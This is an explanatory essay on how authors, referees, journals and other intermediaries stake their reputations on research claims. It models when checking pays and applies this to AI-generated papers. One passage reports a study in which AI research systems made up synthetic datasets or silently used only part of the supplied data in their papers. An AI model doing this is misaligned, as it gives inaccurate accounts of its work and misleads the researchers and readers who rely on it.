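# Reputation staking by intermediaries as a check on AI-generated research claims

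## Who vouches for a research claim, and what they risk

Reputation staking is the practice by which people and institutions lend their names to a claim and accept a loss of standing if it proves false. Scientific research depends heavily on it. Readers who are told that a drug works, or that an old conjecture now has a proof, can rarely repeat the trial or follow the argument, so they rely on the names of the authors, journal, university or newspaper behind the claim. Each of these is a voucher, or intermediary, between the maker of the claim and its readers. A voucher's stake is the reputation it would lose over a bad claim, and whatever that reputation earns, such as grants, jobs or subscriptions.

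Much of this vouching happens through peer review, in which a journal or conference editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, called referees, and decides with their advice whether to publish it. Referees are usually unpaid and anonymous. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, often on arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science. A journal can retract, or formally withdraw, a paper it has published if it concludes that the paper is unreliable.

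### From the care home to the newspaper

A hypothetical geriatrician, Marta Lind, runs a trial in twelve care homes and finds that residents who take a vitamin pill fall a third less often than those who take a placebo. She has seen the raw records and chosen the analysis, so she knows the claim's weak spots better than anyone who later vouches for it. She still has to trust the nurses who recorded the falls and the pharmacy that packed the pills. If the finding is wrong, she could lose her funding, a promotion and her colleagues' willingness to work with her.

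Lind's co-authors are a statistician, who checks the data file and the code, and a pharmacologist, who reviews what the draft says about dose. Neither visits a care home. Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship: contributing substantially to the work, helping to draft or critically revise it, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of it. The last condition commits co-authors only to making sure that questions about accuracy or integrity are properly investigated, so the pharmacologist can honestly agree to it without rerunning the statistics. Still, both have careers in the same field as Lind, and a scandal would damage their reputations too.

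The university's name is on the paper because Lind works there. Its ethics committee read the trial plan before she recruited anybody, but nobody on its staff checks whether the result is true, because the university relies on having hired trustworthy researchers. If fraud were proven, the university would face an inquiry and lose some of its funders' confidence.

Lind then posts a preprint. The server's moderators check whether the manuscript is real research in a subject they cover, but not whether its claims are true. An essay about arXiv from the research institute Data & Society repeats a description of that server's filter as less peer review than "career review", which looks more at who is submitting than at what they have shown. One false paper hurts a server very little, because the server doesn't guarantee that its papers are correct. Its risk is that readers come to see the whole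 collection as junk.

At the journal, the editor reads the abstract, skims the methods, asks whether subscribers will care, and picks two referees. The editor relies on the referees to judge the substance, and stakes the journal's reputation and some personal reputation on the decision. The referees have the hardest job. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, a referee has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the claims. Lind's referees do this from the manuscript, without seeing the nurses' diaries. Since only the editor knows who they are, they risk little beyond that editor's good opinion by writing a careless report.

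The university's press office works from the accepted paper and Lind's own account of it, treats the journal's acceptance as settling the science, and risks losing reporters' goodwill. A reporter reads the press release and the abstract, phones Lind and one outside expert, and risks a correction under their byline. The newspaper's editors check the quotations and the headline, and risk the newspaper's reputation with its subscribers. Between Lind and the newspaper's readers, only the statistician and the referees have examined the evidence at any length, while the others have relied on documents about it or on other people.

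### The four parts of a staked reputation

A voucher stakes its reputation on a claim, in the full sense, when four things are in place:

- Something to lose: the voucher has standing that it values and that others can take away.
- A check: the voucher does something, before lending its name, that would catch at least some bad claims.
- A chance of being found out: the exposure rate, which is the probability that a bad claim later comes to light and that people trace it to those who vouched for it, is above zero.
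- A penalty: when that happens, the voucher does in fact lose.

Most of the people and institutions around Lind's paper either have little to lose or do little checking. The university has a great deal to lose but hardly checks the particular finding. The anonymous referee may check carefully but risks almost no public standing. Whether a possible loss is big enough to justify careful checking depends on how large the loss is and how much work the checking takes.

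Under a rule that arXiv clarified in 2026, authors who submit unchecked output from a large language model risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as CERN Courier (2026) reported. The examples that 404 Media published include references to papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to put in the real numbers. The stake is access to the server, the check is reading one's own manuscript, any reader can expose the lapse by looking up a reference, and the penalty is fixed. The rule catches only carelessness that is visible in the manuscript, so an author who deletes the note but keeps the invented numbers runs no risk under it.

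Staking money differs from staking a reputation. A person who posts a bond chooses the sum in advance, hands it to a third party and forfeits it under a stated rule, and anybody with cash can do it. A reputation takes years of earlier claims to build, it backs all of a person's work at once, and how much of it a mistake destroys depends on what other people conclude. So a newcomer has almost no reputation to stake, even when right. Checking a claim oneself differs from both because it removes some of the need for trust. A second statistician who downloads Lind's data and reruns the analysis no longer has to trust anyone else's arithmetic, but she still has to trust the nurses' reports of the falls.

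### Why trust has to run through other people

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even a diligent reader has to rely on others to vouch for claims. He considers a layperson, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, believes it. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. In Hardwig's view, B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because A's data support the claim and the case grows no stronger when B learns that A has them. A chain of such appeals is therefore sound only if someone at the end of it holds the evidence. B's belief is rational even if B cannot gather, judge or even understand that evidence. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, because there is far more to know than one person can learn.

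Someone who relies on an expert can check up on that expert only by asking another one, which in Hardwig's words has "only extended and refined this reliance". Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, five groups in different places divided up the analysis, and 47 of the 300,000 measured events were of the kind they wanted. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was produced.

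Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts the dependence but rejects the claim that B has no evidence. If that is right, a voucher's word is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how reliable the voucher is. The dispute changes little for the newspaper reader, who on either view needs grounds for thinking the voucher competent and honest. Hardwig says laypeople can still challenge an expert by asking whether the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such questions carry more weight from outsiders than from peers, who can test the argument directly. A stake is useful here because a reader who cannot follow Lind's statistics can still ask who would suffer if they were wrong.

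Readers rarely meet the experts behind a research claim. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on misinformation, describes a web of knowledge intermediaries, including journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, who carry information from researchers to the public. It distinguishes internal trust, which experts place in each other's data and methods, from external trust, which non-experts place in what experts produce and which may rest on different signs. The paper mostly assumes, rather than shows, that intermediaries who contest one another will together give people reasonable access to sound information. That assumption seems to depend on staking, because being contradicted disciplines a newspaper only if the newspaper loses something by it.

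### What counts as AI-generated research

An AI-generated research claim is a scientific or technical claim whose argument, data analysis or text came mainly from an AI system. Lind's finding would be AI-generated if a chatbot picked the statistical test, wrote the code and drafted the results, even though the data came from real patients, but not if she only asked it to smooth her English. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, warn against lumping together traces of AI in the wording of papers, AI use that authors disclose, and substantive AI contributions to a proof or an analysis. These need separate measures and can change at different rates.

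*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) is a borderline case of AI-generated research. The researchers used an AI system to automate parts of a project on training neural networks, and they verified and edited the manuscript themselves. ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference, accepted it as a main talk. The researchers insist that the paper was the work of humans using a tool and that they remain responsible for it.

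In the most extreme case, AI produces the whole paper, from idea to references. The best-known early example is *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, which wrote the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Nobody edited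 the manuscripts, but people chose the most promising outputs at each stage, looking at whether the code ran and did what the idea required. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that got in, so no author put their name to a published result.

By late 2026, AI systems that produce research papers were cheap and numerous. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one for 417 hours and obtained 166 papers on AI topics at about $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code and logs assessed 140 of them and gave an average rating of 3.17 out of 10, where 6 is the mark for acceptance. Sixteen papers reached that mark, 14 of them based on a single reviewer's rating, and reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39. Later results are much stronger. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that a Google Cloud system improved on the best human method in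 86 of 107 problems taken from published papers, by 25% on average. AI reviewers also scored its manuscripts above accepted conference papers, but AI reviewers can be lenient. An earlier one built by Yamada and colleagues accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected, against 17% for human referees in a comparable test. The gains in performance are therefore better established than the quality of the papers.

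The human share is also shrinking in other ways. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which the system chose its own question and received no research advice before the paper was done. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that an AI system running a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden proposes and tests hypotheses about yeast with minimal human intervention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, which its advising mathematicians called "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

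### Who carries the stake when AI does the work

Reputational penalties work on people who care about their future standing and who can be excluded. An AI system has no career to lose, and banning a model would achieve little when it can write under another person's name the next day. One venue has accepted papers with AI systems as first authors, but the usual rule is against it. arXiv tells authors not to list AI tools as authors, and holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of it, however they produced it. The people who pass the work on risk their reputations, and sometimes the company behind the model does too. OpenAI put its own name to the October manuscripts, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three proofs withdrawn and fourteen repaired within days.

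The person who signs may know much less than Lind does about her trial. Ma points out that producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and labour, which filtered out some bad work. Now, Ma notes, an author can leave a system to write up an argument that nobody has thought through. Such an author is in roughly the same position towards their own paper as Hardwig's layperson is towards the expert. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that the two systems they tested sometimes made up synthetic datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. An automated auditor that saw only the finished paper judged whether such flaws were present with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

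Signing responsibly therefore means checking the work behind the manuscript, which uses up time the system had saved. Tang and colleagues did this for only a small part of their output. Before submitting selected papers to arXiv, they had people check the facts, the citations and whether each paper matched its underlying files, and they labelled the papers as AI-generated. The rest, both successes and failures, stayed on the project's website as a record of what the system had produced.

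## When the risk of losing a reputation pays for careful checking

Checking a claim takes an intermediary's time now, while the loss of reputation it guards against is uncertain and may be years away. Economists first studied this trade-off in firms whose customers cannot judge a product until they have bought it. Legal scholars later applied the reasoning to auditors and investment banks, whose work is closer to that of a journal.

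### The premium on a good name

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court enforces the promise of quality. They assumed that a buyer who receives a shoddy product tells all the others at no cost, and that nobody trusts that seller's promises again. Even then, the threat of losing future sales doesn't deter cheating if the seller charges only what a good product costs to make. Honest sales at that price bring no profit, so the seller loses nothing by giving them up, while one round of shoddy goods at the full price brings a quick gain. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality.

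A seller whose price is above cost earns a stream of extra income, and stays honest if the present value of that stream exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra income to "protection money" that buyers pay to have the seller's promise kept. Rivals cannot compete it away by charging less, because buyers take a lower price as a sign of lower quality. They compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm cheats, such as a logo or an advertising campaign, and this spending works like collateral for a loan.

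Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the size of the premium. Suppose a high-quality product costs 10 to make, the lowest-quality one on the market costs 4, and the interest rate is 5% per period. A seller who keeps quality up earns the price minus 10 every period. One who cuts quality earns the price minus 4 once and then has to leave the market. The two strategies are worth the same at a price of 10.30. In general, this break-even price is p = h + r(h − l), where h and l are the costs of high and lowest quality and r is the interest rate.

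The same formula gives the cost of building a reputation. A newcomer has no record, so buyers pay only 4 for its first product, which cost 10 to make. The later premium of 0.30 per period is a 5% return on that loss of 6. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) says the premium both deters cheating and repays the investment.

The premium needed to keep a seller honest is much larger when buyers detect quality slowly or only some of the time. If buyers notice a product's true quality only one time in five, the premium in this example has to be 1.50, five times as large. If they always notice but take ten periods to do so, it has to be about 3.77. Shapiro (1982), *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards quality with a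 lag.

Klein and Leffler identify two conditions under which no price premium is enough to deter cheating. The first is that everybody knows when a firm will close. The firm has nothing to lose by cheating in its last period, so buyers won't trust it then. That leaves it with nothing to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this. The second condition is that a cheat can expand output enormously before buyers catch on. At 5% interest, no premium is enough if output can increase by about twenty times its normal level. Klein and Leffler thought most producers could not expand that much, but an author with an automated research system like the one Tang and colleagues ran may be able to.

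A respected journal earns something like the premium, because its name attracts better papers and more subscriptions, but Lind's referees, who are anonymous and unpaid, earn none. On this theory, the referees' care can't come from fear for their public standing, so it must come mostly from duty or interest in the subject.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A journal examines other people's work and tells the public something about it, which economists call certification. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum. Buyers think the worst of any seller without the certificate, so almost every seller will pay for one. If the certifier revealed exact scores, the certificate would be less attractive to sellers near the bottom, and the certifier would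 have to lower its fee to keep them. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

Pass marks of this kind are common. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that Underwriters Laboratory, a product-safety tester, typically publishes only that a product passed and keeps the exact results confidential. Even a coarse certificate does some good. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* that having a certifier gives sellers more reason to supply good products, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

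Journal acceptance is also a pass mark, so a reader of Lind's paper cannot tell whether the referees admired it or let it through after an argument. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, adds that a journal short of referees has to decide which papers to examine before it decides what to disclose about them. Acceptance therefore doesn't show readers how well a paper did in review or how thoroughly it was checked.

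Chemmanur and Fulghieri (1994), in *Investment Bank Reputation, Information Production, and Financial Intermediation*, studied the same problem of hidden carelessness in finance. An investment bank is supposed to evaluate a company before selling its new shares. Strict evaluation is expensive and investors cannot observe it, so the bank is tempted to skimp. Investors have to judge the bank by how its earlier share issues turned out. A careless intermediary therefore looks the same to outsiders as a careful one until its failures are exposed.

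Such intermediaries still save a great deal of duplicated work by vouching for claims. In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, Gilson and Kraakman (1984) argued that share prices absorb a fact faster when more traders know it, and that more traders know it when it costs less to find out. That cost depends on the institutions that produce, verify and analyse information. If one bank or auditor verifies a company's accounts, thousands of investors don't have to. Two decades later, after the scandals of the early 2000s, Gilson and Kraakman still thought these institutions were decisive but had become "more skeptical" of their efficiency.

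### The checking condition

Whether a voucher should check a claim depends on the value of its reputation, V; the cost of checking the claim, c, in the same units; the share of claims that are bad, b; and the exposure rate, d. We assume for now that a check catches every bad claim and that an exposure immediately destroys the whole reputation.

A voucher who skips the check backs a bad claim with probability b, and others discover the error with probability d. If the voucher then loses a reputation worth V, the expected loss from not checking is V·b·d. Checking avoids that loss at a cost of c, so it is worthwhile when V·b·d > c.

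Suppose a voucher's reputation is worth 100, checking a claim costs 1, one claim in ten is bad, and one bad claim in five is exposed. The expected loss from skipping the check is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, which is more than the cost of checking, so the voucher should check. With the other figures unchanged, a voucher whose reputation is worth less than 50 should not.

Under this condition, vouchers have less reason to check claims from trustworthy people. If only one claim in twenty is bad, the expected loss falls to 1 and checking only breaks even. A journal that has long received sound work therefore has little incentive to inspect the next paper closely. If the share of bad papers then rises without the editor noticing, the journal keeps checking as little as before.

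### One reputation behind many claims

Most vouchers back more than one claim. If a voucher backs N claims without checking any, and the claims go wrong independently, the probability that no bad claim comes to light is (1 − b·d)^N. The expected loss is therefore V·(1 − (1 − b·d)^N), while checking every claim costs N·c. With the same figures, the two compare as follows.

| Claims backed | Cost of checking all | Expected loss from checking none |
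|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 55.4 |
| 80 | 80 | 80.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 86.7 |
| 200 | 200 | 98.2 |

Beyond 80 claims, checking nothing costs less than checking every claim. Each check costs 1, but the expected loss from not checking can never exceed 100, because a reputation can be lost only once. An intermediary that vouches for 200 unchecked claims will almost certainly lose its reputation, but that loss of 100 is still less than the 200 it would have spent on checks.

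Checking only some of the claims does not help. A voucher with 80 claims who checks half of them pays 40 for the checks and expects to lose 55.4 on the rest. The total of 95.4 is worse than checking all of them or none. Each unchecked claim adds less risk than the one before it, because the reputation may already be gone by the time that claim proves wrong. The first unchecked claim adds 2 to the expected loss, but the 36th adds only 0.99, which is less than a check costs. Anyone who has skipped 35 checks therefore does better to skip the rest than to check them.

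If the voucher leaves u claims unchecked, its total cost is (N − u)·c + V·(1 − (1 − b·d)^u). Plotted against u, this cost is a curve that bends downwards throughout, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. The voucher therefore checks either everything or nothing, and crossing the limit by a single claim can switch it from one to the other.

Better detection raises the limit relatively little. If readers exposed every bad claim instead of one in five, the voucher would check up to 99 claims instead of 80. The limit cannot exceed V/c, here 100, because the voucher would then spend more on checking than the reputation is worth. With one in five bad claims exposed, doubling the value of the reputation or halving the cost of a check raises the limit from 80 to 196. A higher exposure rate matters far more to a voucher with few claims, because it can determine whether checking is worthwhile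 at all.

This is a reason to limit how many claims one voucher may back. At these figures, a voucher allowed to back 500 claims checks none of them, and about 50 bad ones go out under its name. If the same voucher is limited to 50 claims, checking them all costs 50 and not checking carries an expected loss of 63.6, so it checks every one. The monthly limit arXiv placed on each submitter in 2026 has this effect in principle, whatever its purpose. But a limit does nothing when a voucher's name is worth too little to justify the first check, and anyone who can get a new name for free can get around it.

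### Relaxing the assumptions

Real checks miss some bad claims. A check that catches only half of them prevents half of the loss, and in the example, checking a single claim then just breaks even. If a check catches four in five, checking a single claim is still worth doing, but the limit falls from 80 claims to 41.

Delayed exposure also weakens the incentive to check. At 5% interest, a loss of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as about 61 today, and the limit drops to 22 claims. If exposure takes 15 years, checking even one claim isn't worthwhile. Retractions can come many years after publication, and by then a senior author may have retired. This is Klein and Leffler's last-period problem within a single career.

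Total disgrace is also too strong an assumption, since many vouchers survive a mistake. Suppose instead that each exposure removes a fixed amount of reputation. An unchecked claim has a 2% chance of causing that loss, so the loss must be at least 50 to justify a check that costs 1. A voucher with a reputation of 100 who checks nothing will lose all of it after two such exposures, which takes about 100 claims on average. Smaller losses keep the voucher in business longer but give them no reason to check. At a loss of 10 per exposure, for example, the voucher still has some reputation left after nine exposures.

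Papers may also share flaws. If one faulty program produced all of an author's papers, a voucher who finds the fault in one also learns about the others, so checking a small sample can replace a full inspection. This exception to the all-or-nothing rule favours vouchers who know how a batch of papers was produced. It does not apply to errors that differ from paper to paper.

The weakest assumption may be that the value of a reputation, V, stays fixed as the number of claims, N, grows. A voucher that earns a fee for every claim has more to lose as its business expands. If it charges m per claim and pays 1 for each check, its reputation is worth its yearly profit divided by the interest rate. At 5% interest, a voucher with one claim a year needs a fee of more than 3.50 for checking to be worthwhile. One with several hundred claims a year needs only slightly more than 1.05, because it is almost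 certain to be caught within the year if it stops checking. Steady growth therefore doesn't weaken the incentive to check if income grows with it.

Intermediaries have less reason to check each claim carefully when the number of claims grows faster than the income they would lose if their reputation suffered. A well-known professor who signs fifty AI-written papers instead of five does not have ten times as much reputation to lose. A journal that accepts twenty years' worth of papers in one year can collect the fees before readers discover how poorly it checked them.

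Companies also try to carry a good reputation over to new products. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extended Klein and Leffler's model to this practice and found that it works only for a firm with a monopoly on at least one product. The monopoly supplies the profit that the firm would lose by cheating on any product sold under the name. By that reasoning, a publisher that puts a famous journal's name on new journals can make them credible only while the famous journal remains hard to replace.

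### Auditors, and the price of saying no

A voucher who charges for its approval has a further reason not to check, because if it finds a fault it has to refuse the client and lose the fee. With a fee f, the condition for checking becomes V·b·d > c + b·f. In the running example, checking stops being worthwhile once the fee exceeds 10.

A more troubling problem arises just above that level, where a voucher does better by not finding out whether a claim is bad. At a fee of 15, it would turn down a claim it knew to be bad, because the expected loss from backing it, V·d, is 20. Journals that charge authors on acceptance have the same incentive not to check.

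The best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, calls auditors, securities analysts and attorneys "reputational intermediaries", professionals who pledge their reputations to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. Coffee argues that during the 1990s the expected legal cost of going along with a client's misconduct fell while the expected benefit rose, and that companies corrected their past accounts more often as a result.

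The benefit rose because auditors had begun to sell other services. Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that it had once been irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than one per cent of its revenue. By the 1990s the audit had become a way to meet senior managers and sell them consulting and software, so f in the condition had grown to include all the future consulting income. Coffee (2004), in *What Caused Enron?*, rejects the popular explanation that business had become greedier, because inferring a moral decline from the number of scandals assumes what needs to be proved.

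Andersen certainly had a stake. It went from more than 80,000 employees to a few hundred, according to getAbstract's summary of Coffee's book on gatekeepers. Prosecutors also charged the firm with obstructing justice, so lost reputation alone doesn't explain its collapse. Still, Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having a very large V. A much smaller group made the decisions than the tens of thousands of people who bore the loss without ever having worked on Enron. A university or a large publisher has the same structure, with a valuable name and a handful of people who decide what it goes on.

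In a University of Washington article on the scandal, finance professor Jonathan Karpoff drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the financial value of a law-abiding reputation would prevent future Enrons better than tighter regulation could. He based this on a study with John Lott of how fraud affects companies' share prices, and called for no new rules. Such evidence shows that V can be large. But deterrence also depends on how often fraud is discovered and how much the firm earns by ignoring it, and the losses of companies already caught don't measure either.

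### Credit raters before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, AAA being the highest grade, and the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the grade. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave AAA grades to many securities built from pools of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Many of these securities then failed. When accused of being lax on purpose, the agencies replied that this would have been too dangerous for them because their reputation was at stake.

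In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a formal model to test whether the risk of losing its reputation keeps a rating agency strict. They found that it does only if a large enough part of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products, because a scandal would put that other income at risk. Once complex products become a major source of revenue, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it is certain to inflate ratings. They also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA by the three main agencies had risen over the previous eight years.

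The result about good reputations seems to contradict the checking condition, in which a larger V always favours care. This is probably because reputation in their model means investors' confidence in the agency's honesty. An agency that investors already trust almost fully gains little from another honest rating, and it can sell inflated ratings for more. A newcomer still trying to win trust may be more careful.

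The value of a reputation can also change over time. According to Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, it depends on fee income, default rates, competition for skilled analysts, and expectations about the future. During a boom, fees are high and few borrowers default, so a bad rating brings in more money and is less likely to be discovered. Some of the inflated grades were probably honest errors, because the agencies underestimated how many mortgages in different regions could fail together. Outsiders find it hard to tell such errors from deliberate laxity, and the AAA label itself did not help investors do so.

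Pagano and Volpin (2009), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, treat the lack of detail in ratings as a failure alongside inflated grades. They propose that investors pay for ratings and that everyone get free access to data on the underlying loans. For research, the nearest equivalent is publishing a paper's data and code, so that outsiders can check the claim without relying on the journal's acceptance.

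The agencies were punished much less severely than Andersen, and the three main firms stayed in business. A paper from the Manhattan Institute (2009) recounts allegations by former Moody's executives that the company kept knowingly inflating some ratings even after the crash. Moody's denied the allegations. If they were true, the agency still found leniency worthwhile after its most damaging errors had been exposed worldwide.

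Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, defend reputation against this evidence. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, and they focus on regulators' reliance on ratings rather than on who pays for them. When rules tie the capital a bank must hold to the ratings of its bonds, the bank needs high ratings whether or not it believes them. The agency can then lose investors' trust without losing its customers. Journals are in a similar position when promotion committees count publications, since authors need acceptances even from journals that nobody reads.

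## What several vouchers in a row add

A research claim usually reaches the public through several vouchers. Marta Lind's trial passes through a statistician, two referees, an editor, a press office and a reporter, each relying in part on the ones before. A long chain may make readers feel safer, and sometimes they are much safer, but sometimes the extra vouchers add nothing or even make things worse.

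### Independent and shared errors

If each checker misses 30% of the bad claims that reach them, 9% get past two checkers and 2.7% get past three. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, makes the same calculation for people inspecting components for faults, but adds that people who check the same thing are rarely independent of each other.

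Checkers are independent if a bad claim that fooled the first is no more likely than any other bad claim to fool the second. If each checker misses 30% of bad claims and they all miss the same ones, 30% get through however many checkers there are. Most chains probably fall between these two cases. Suppose one bad claim in ten has a fault that nobody in the chain could detect, perhaps because it lies in records that none of them sees. A checker who misses 30% overall then misses about 22% of the remaining bad claims. If the checkers' misses on those remaining claims are independent, about 14% of all bad claims get past two checkers and 11% get past three.

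| Checkers in a row | Errors independent | One bad claim in ten invisible to all | All miss the same claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.0% | 30% |

With the shared blind spot, a second checker halves the number of misses, but a fifth barely reduces it. The share of errors missed cannot fall below 10% unless someone in the chain looks at evidence the others don't see. In Lind's trial, the nurses may have recorded falls less carefully in the group that took the pill. The statistician, both referees and the reporter all work from numbers drawn from the same diaries, so none of them would notice. Another reader of the manuscript would add less protection than one afternoon spent comparing the diaries with hospital admissions. Checkers can also share a blind spot because they trained in the same field or consulted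 the same AI model.

The miss rates multiply only if a claim has to get past every checker. When a newspaper reports Lind's preprint before any referee has read it, the claim has skipped its most careful readers, but people see the same newspaper's name on the story. Rejection may not stop a bad paper, since its author can send it elsewhere. If five journals in turn each apply three independent checkers, the chance that at least one journal accepts a given bad paper is about 13%, compared with 2.7% for a single journal.

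### The mix of claims coming in

How far readers can trust the claims that get through also depends on the proportion of bad claims submitted. Suppose three independent checkers pass every good claim and together let through 2.7% of bad ones. If they receive 900 good claims and 100 bad ones, about 2.7 bad claims get through and make up 0.3% of the output. If they receive 900 of each, about 24 bad claims get through and make up 2.6% of the output. That share is about nine times as high, although the checkers are just as good.

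In general, the ratio of bad to good claims in the output equals the ratio in the input multiplied by the chain's miss rate. If half the incoming claims are bad, the chain can miss only about 0.3% of them to keep the output as clean as before. Adding two more checkers would be enough if all the checkers were fully independent, but no number would be enough with the blind spot in the table, because more than 9% of the approved claims would always be bad. A flood of poor papers therefore harms readers most where the vouchers already share blind spots.

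These calculations also leave out good claims that checkers wrongly reject. If each of the three independently rejects one good claim in ten, and a single objection blocks publication, the chain loses 27% of the good claims. Having two radiologists read each breast X-ray involves the same trade-off. Of the studies that Cymek reviews, some found a small gain in cancers detected, one found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the gain.

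### Why each checker may do less

People who know that others will check may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. If this leads each of three checkers to miss 70% of bad claims instead of 30%, then 34% get past all three even when their errors are independent, which is more than one careful checker would miss. Three checkers do worse than one careful checker when each misses more than about 67%, and two do worse when each misses more than about 55%.

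The economic theory of this comes from Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border's (2004) lecture notes of the same name set out the model. Each team member chooses how hard to work and cares only about their own effort and pay. Members can observe the team's total earnings but not one another's effort. If three people split the earnings equally, extra work that brings in 3 gives the person who did it only 1, so each stops working too early. Holmstrom concludes that someone has to administer incentives that "do not balance the budget", meaning that the payments do not add up to the team's earnings. One such scheme withholds everybody's pay when the total falls short, so anyone whose slacking causes a shortfall loses their full pay.

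The same problem appears when several vouchers each decide whether to check. In the running example, a reputation is worth 100, a check costs 1 and an unchecked claim carries an expected loss of 2. A check catches 70% of bad claims and so saves 1.4, which means a voucher working alone should check. If another voucher also checks, only 30% of the bad claims still need catching, and the second check saves 0.42, less than it costs. If two others check, a third check saves about 0.13, and a voucher would need a reputation worth nearly 800 to justify checking.

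Each voucher would prefer that someone else do the checking. Suppose two vouchers decide without knowing what the other will do, and each loses its whole reputation if a bad claim comes to light. Checking is worthwhile for one only if the other is unlikely enough to check, so in equilibrium each checks about 41% of the time. As a result, 51% of bad claims get past both, compared with 30% for a single voucher who always checks. With three vouchers the figure rises to 60%. It falls back to 30% if everyone knows which voucher is responsible, because that one then checks and the others don't. If the three split the blame for a bad claim, so that each loses only a third of its reputation, none of them has a reason to check.

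Experiments confirm that people make less effort when others are also checking, though the drop is usually smaller than these calculations suggest. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people had to catch an automated system's failures while doing other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each worked about as hard as someone alone and the pair did better. An anonymous referee gets almost no individual feedback, except from the editor.

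A second checker's effort can also depend on what they know about the first. In Cymek's two experiments, people searched simulated breast X-rays for rare targets, either alone or in pairs, with one person checking after the other. When the second person could not see what the first had marked, neither reduced their effort. When the second person could see the marks, they searched for a significantly shorter time. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier study, closer to refereeing, in which people looked for errors in a document. They spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not if the first reader was less reliable.

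At most journals, referees write their reports without seeing one another's, like the pairs who could not see each other's marks. Editors, press offices and reporters know the earlier verdicts. When a famous journal accepts a paper, a press officer therefore knows that a very reliable reader has already checked it, and the second reader in the document study did worse under that condition.

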